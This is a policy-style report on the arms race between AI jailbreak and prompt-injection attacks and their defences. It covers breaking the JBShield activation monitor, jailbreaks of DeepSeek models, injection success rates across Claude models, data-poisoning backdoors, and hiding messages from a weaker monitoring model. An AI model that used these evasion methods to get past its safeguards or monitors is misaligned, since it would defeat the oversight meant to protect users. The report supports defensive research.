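The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested may still be useful. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model. They did not measure how much harder each defence made the attack. ARI, a US policy group, argues that defenders should aim to make attacks more difficult, expensive and risky, since some weaknesses will always remain. A defence that fails 90% of the time against an expert with a large budget might still stop most amateurs. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence separately, while companies often combine several.

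### JBShield broken and replaced

A 2026 re-test shows that adaptive testing, even when attempted, can be too weak. JBShield checks a model's activations for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its designers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded. They also tested attacks altered to weaken the harm signal.

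Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better attack of that kind in *Revisiting JBShield*. Because JBShield needs both signals, an attacker only has to suppress one. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and 53.4% in the best case. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples didn't solve the problem.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, which checks for consistent signals across several layers of the model. An attacker has to suppress the model's tendency to refuse while making its activations resemble those for a harmless prompt, and these aims conflict. Their best attack, designed with full knowledge of the new defence, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. If that multiple is relative to their attack on JBShield, each success takes about 86 times as much computing as one against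 JBShield.

That would be a large gain for the defender, but Derya and Sunar designed both the defence and the attack on it, as JBShield's designers did. Their 7% is best treated as provisional until someone who wants to break the defence has tried to.

### Protection depends on the developer

Average progress also gives little protection against an attacker who can choose which model to use. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every plain request, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

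One of the three jailbreaks took only about 15 minutes of work because someone had already posted it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Struppek and colleagues rightly point out that nobody can patch copies of open-weight models already in use, but they ran these tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier to block a jailbreak that was already public.

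DeepSeek had already performed badly in early 2025, when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). The two tests used different prompts, so they can't show a precise trend, but the results give no sign that DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks improved between them.

UK AISI's experts needed about 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one recent frontier model and about five hours to find one for another company's model in the same subject. An open-weight model took them about 20 minutes.

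These differences have little to do with how capable the models are. In the public competition that Davies's team ran, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to be slightly more robust (a correlation of about 0.31). The comparison used models from 2025 and one measure of capability, and a weak correlation across companies could hide a stronger trend within a single company's models.

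UK AISI points out that greater model capability can even help an attacker. If the main model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't, an attacker and the main model can exchange messages that the monitor can't assess.

More recent rankings by the security company F5 fit Davies's view that robustness comes mostly from investment. Grok 4.5 entered the ranking in last place in August, while Fable 5 entered at the top (F5, 2026). A later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third and places Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, above Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. F5's scores come from its own tests and are weak evidence of how well models resist determined experts, but a developer that rises from last place to third within a few releases probably had known weaknesses to fix.

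FAR.AI likewise says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack with an existing defence, so the companies that are behind could improve quickly. This doesn't help the leaders much. Their problem is harder because their remaining weaknesses may need new defences.

Strong safeguards on the best models are still worth having when weaker models exist, because they can delay when criminals get a dangerous ability and give others time to prepare. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In December 2025 it cited estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, safeguards on a new closed model give defenders less than a year to fix their software before an open-weight model, whose safeguards can be removed, can find the same flaws.

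### Injection success across one developer's models

Anthropic has published results for successive models on the same prompt injection tests. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's browser test in June 2026, with extended reasoning switched on. Each attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios.

| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards then in use | Updated safeguards |
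|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 24.7% | 1.16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was the newest and most capable of the four, but without added safeguards it was about five times as vulnerable as Mythos Preview. The updated safeguards made a much larger and more consistent difference than the choice of model. But Anthropic built them after seeing these attacks succeed, so the zeros partly reflect testing against known attacks. As Nasr and colleagues' work shows, new attacks designed against the updated safeguards might do better.

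Results from September 2026 show a clearer improvement between generations. On a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 6.5% of the time against Fable 5, released in June, 4.8% against Opus 5, released in July, and 1.0% against Fable 5.1, released in September. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

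Those figures are comparable only because all the models faced the same version of the benchmark. The published rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5 were 2.8% and 2.0% in July, and both had more than doubled by September, although the underlying models were the same. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results, and the tests now included cases in which an older model answered after a classifier blocked the request. A buyer comparing Opus 5's two figures would wrongly conclude that the model had become less secure. Comparing an old model's score on an old test with a new model's score on a new test can be just as misleading.

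Fable 5.1 showed almost no improvement over Fable 5 in a separate coding test. Gray Swan used the test scenarios to train an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newer ones. It succeeded in 9.70% of attempts against Fable 5, 9.26% against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5.

The cause was another safeguard, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, which flagged most of these coding tasks, so Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. When Opus 4.8 answered, 9.77% of attacks succeeded, compared with none in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The classifier, designed to stop users from misusing the model, had therefore made those users easier to attack. Adding an injection detector lowered the overall success rate to 2.05%, and Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

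Anthropic's models have also become harder to jailbreak. In June, the company reported that an automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 57% and Fable 5 only 5%. Fable 5's classifiers also blocked much more legitimate security work, so part of that improvement came with a loss for users. Fable 5.1 is better evidence of progress. By September, it was about as robust as Fable 5 in an updated version of the test and blocked far fewer defensive coding requests.

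### The pace of poisoning defences

It is much harder to tell whether defences against data poisoning are gaining on attacks. Nasr and colleagues list poisoning and backdoor defences among those that have repeatedly failed once researchers designed attacks for them. That suggests the same weakness in testing, but it doesn't show how quickly attacks or defences are improving.

Attack research advanced in the year after the 250-document study, moving from backdoors that produce gibberish to ones that make an agent run an attacker's commands, though the newer attacks used far more poisoned documents. On the defensive side, Microsoft's scanner can find some backdoors without knowing the trigger. These results don't show which side advanced further, because no published test has tried the scanner against the newest attacks.

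The usual measures also work poorly for poisoning. An attacker can't test a thousand poisoned datasets on a company's next model to see which works, and defenders don't know how many attempts failed unnoticed. A more useful measure would be the number of documents an attacker has to plant for a backdoor to survive a developer's filters and later training. Researchers could track that number from year to year on open datasets, but they would still learn little from it about a leading company whose data and filters are secret.

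### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers and defenders both now use AI for some of their work, and there are reasons to think it helps attackers more. FAR.AI found that for some models, an attacker with expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as one without it. If an AI model can supply that expertise, amateurs gain the most. Anthropic's automated attacker can send a model up to 400 messages, backtrack when blocked, and split a task into smaller pieces. A criminal could build something similar from an open-weight model without safeguards and run it day and night.

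Developers can use the same kind of attacker first. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers partly on attacks generated by its own automated testers. A leading developer also has its newest model before anyone else does, including a version that doesn't refuse, and has more computing power than most criminals. It can read the model's activations and see every failed attempt on its service, while an outsider sees only the replies.

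Whether better search for weaknesses helps developers or attackers more depends partly on how many weaknesses a model has. If the number is limited, a developer that searches harder than its attackers can fix most of them before release. But if each fix leaves many similar weaknesses in place, better search helps the attacker, who needs only one. The evidence on prompt injection points towards the second case. Ye and colleagues, quoted in Willison (2026), expect defenders to keep patching one attack after another unless models learn to reliably identify who wrote each piece of text.

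Nasr and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about both arguments. In 2025 they found that automated attacks on language models were still slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely did better. Automated attackers have improved since then, but the results for Fable 5 still involved weeks of human work. An AI that matched the best human attackers would be a bigger change than today's tools, and developers would have access to it too.

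CNAS says the advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders before, and wants government agencies and developers to meet monthly to assess which side has it. At present it seems to depend mainly on who controls the model. AI probably helps defenders more when a company runs a closed model, invests heavily in safeguards and watches for repeated attacks. It helps attackers more with open-weight models, because anyone can attack them in private for as long as they like and the developer can't patch them.

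Agents fall between these cases because the company that runs the model can update it, but an attacker can still rehearse a prompt injection in private. More computing power helps the attacker find words that fool the model, but it doesn't help them make a payment that the bank's software refuses to send. Limits outside the model should therefore lose less of their value as automated attackers improve.
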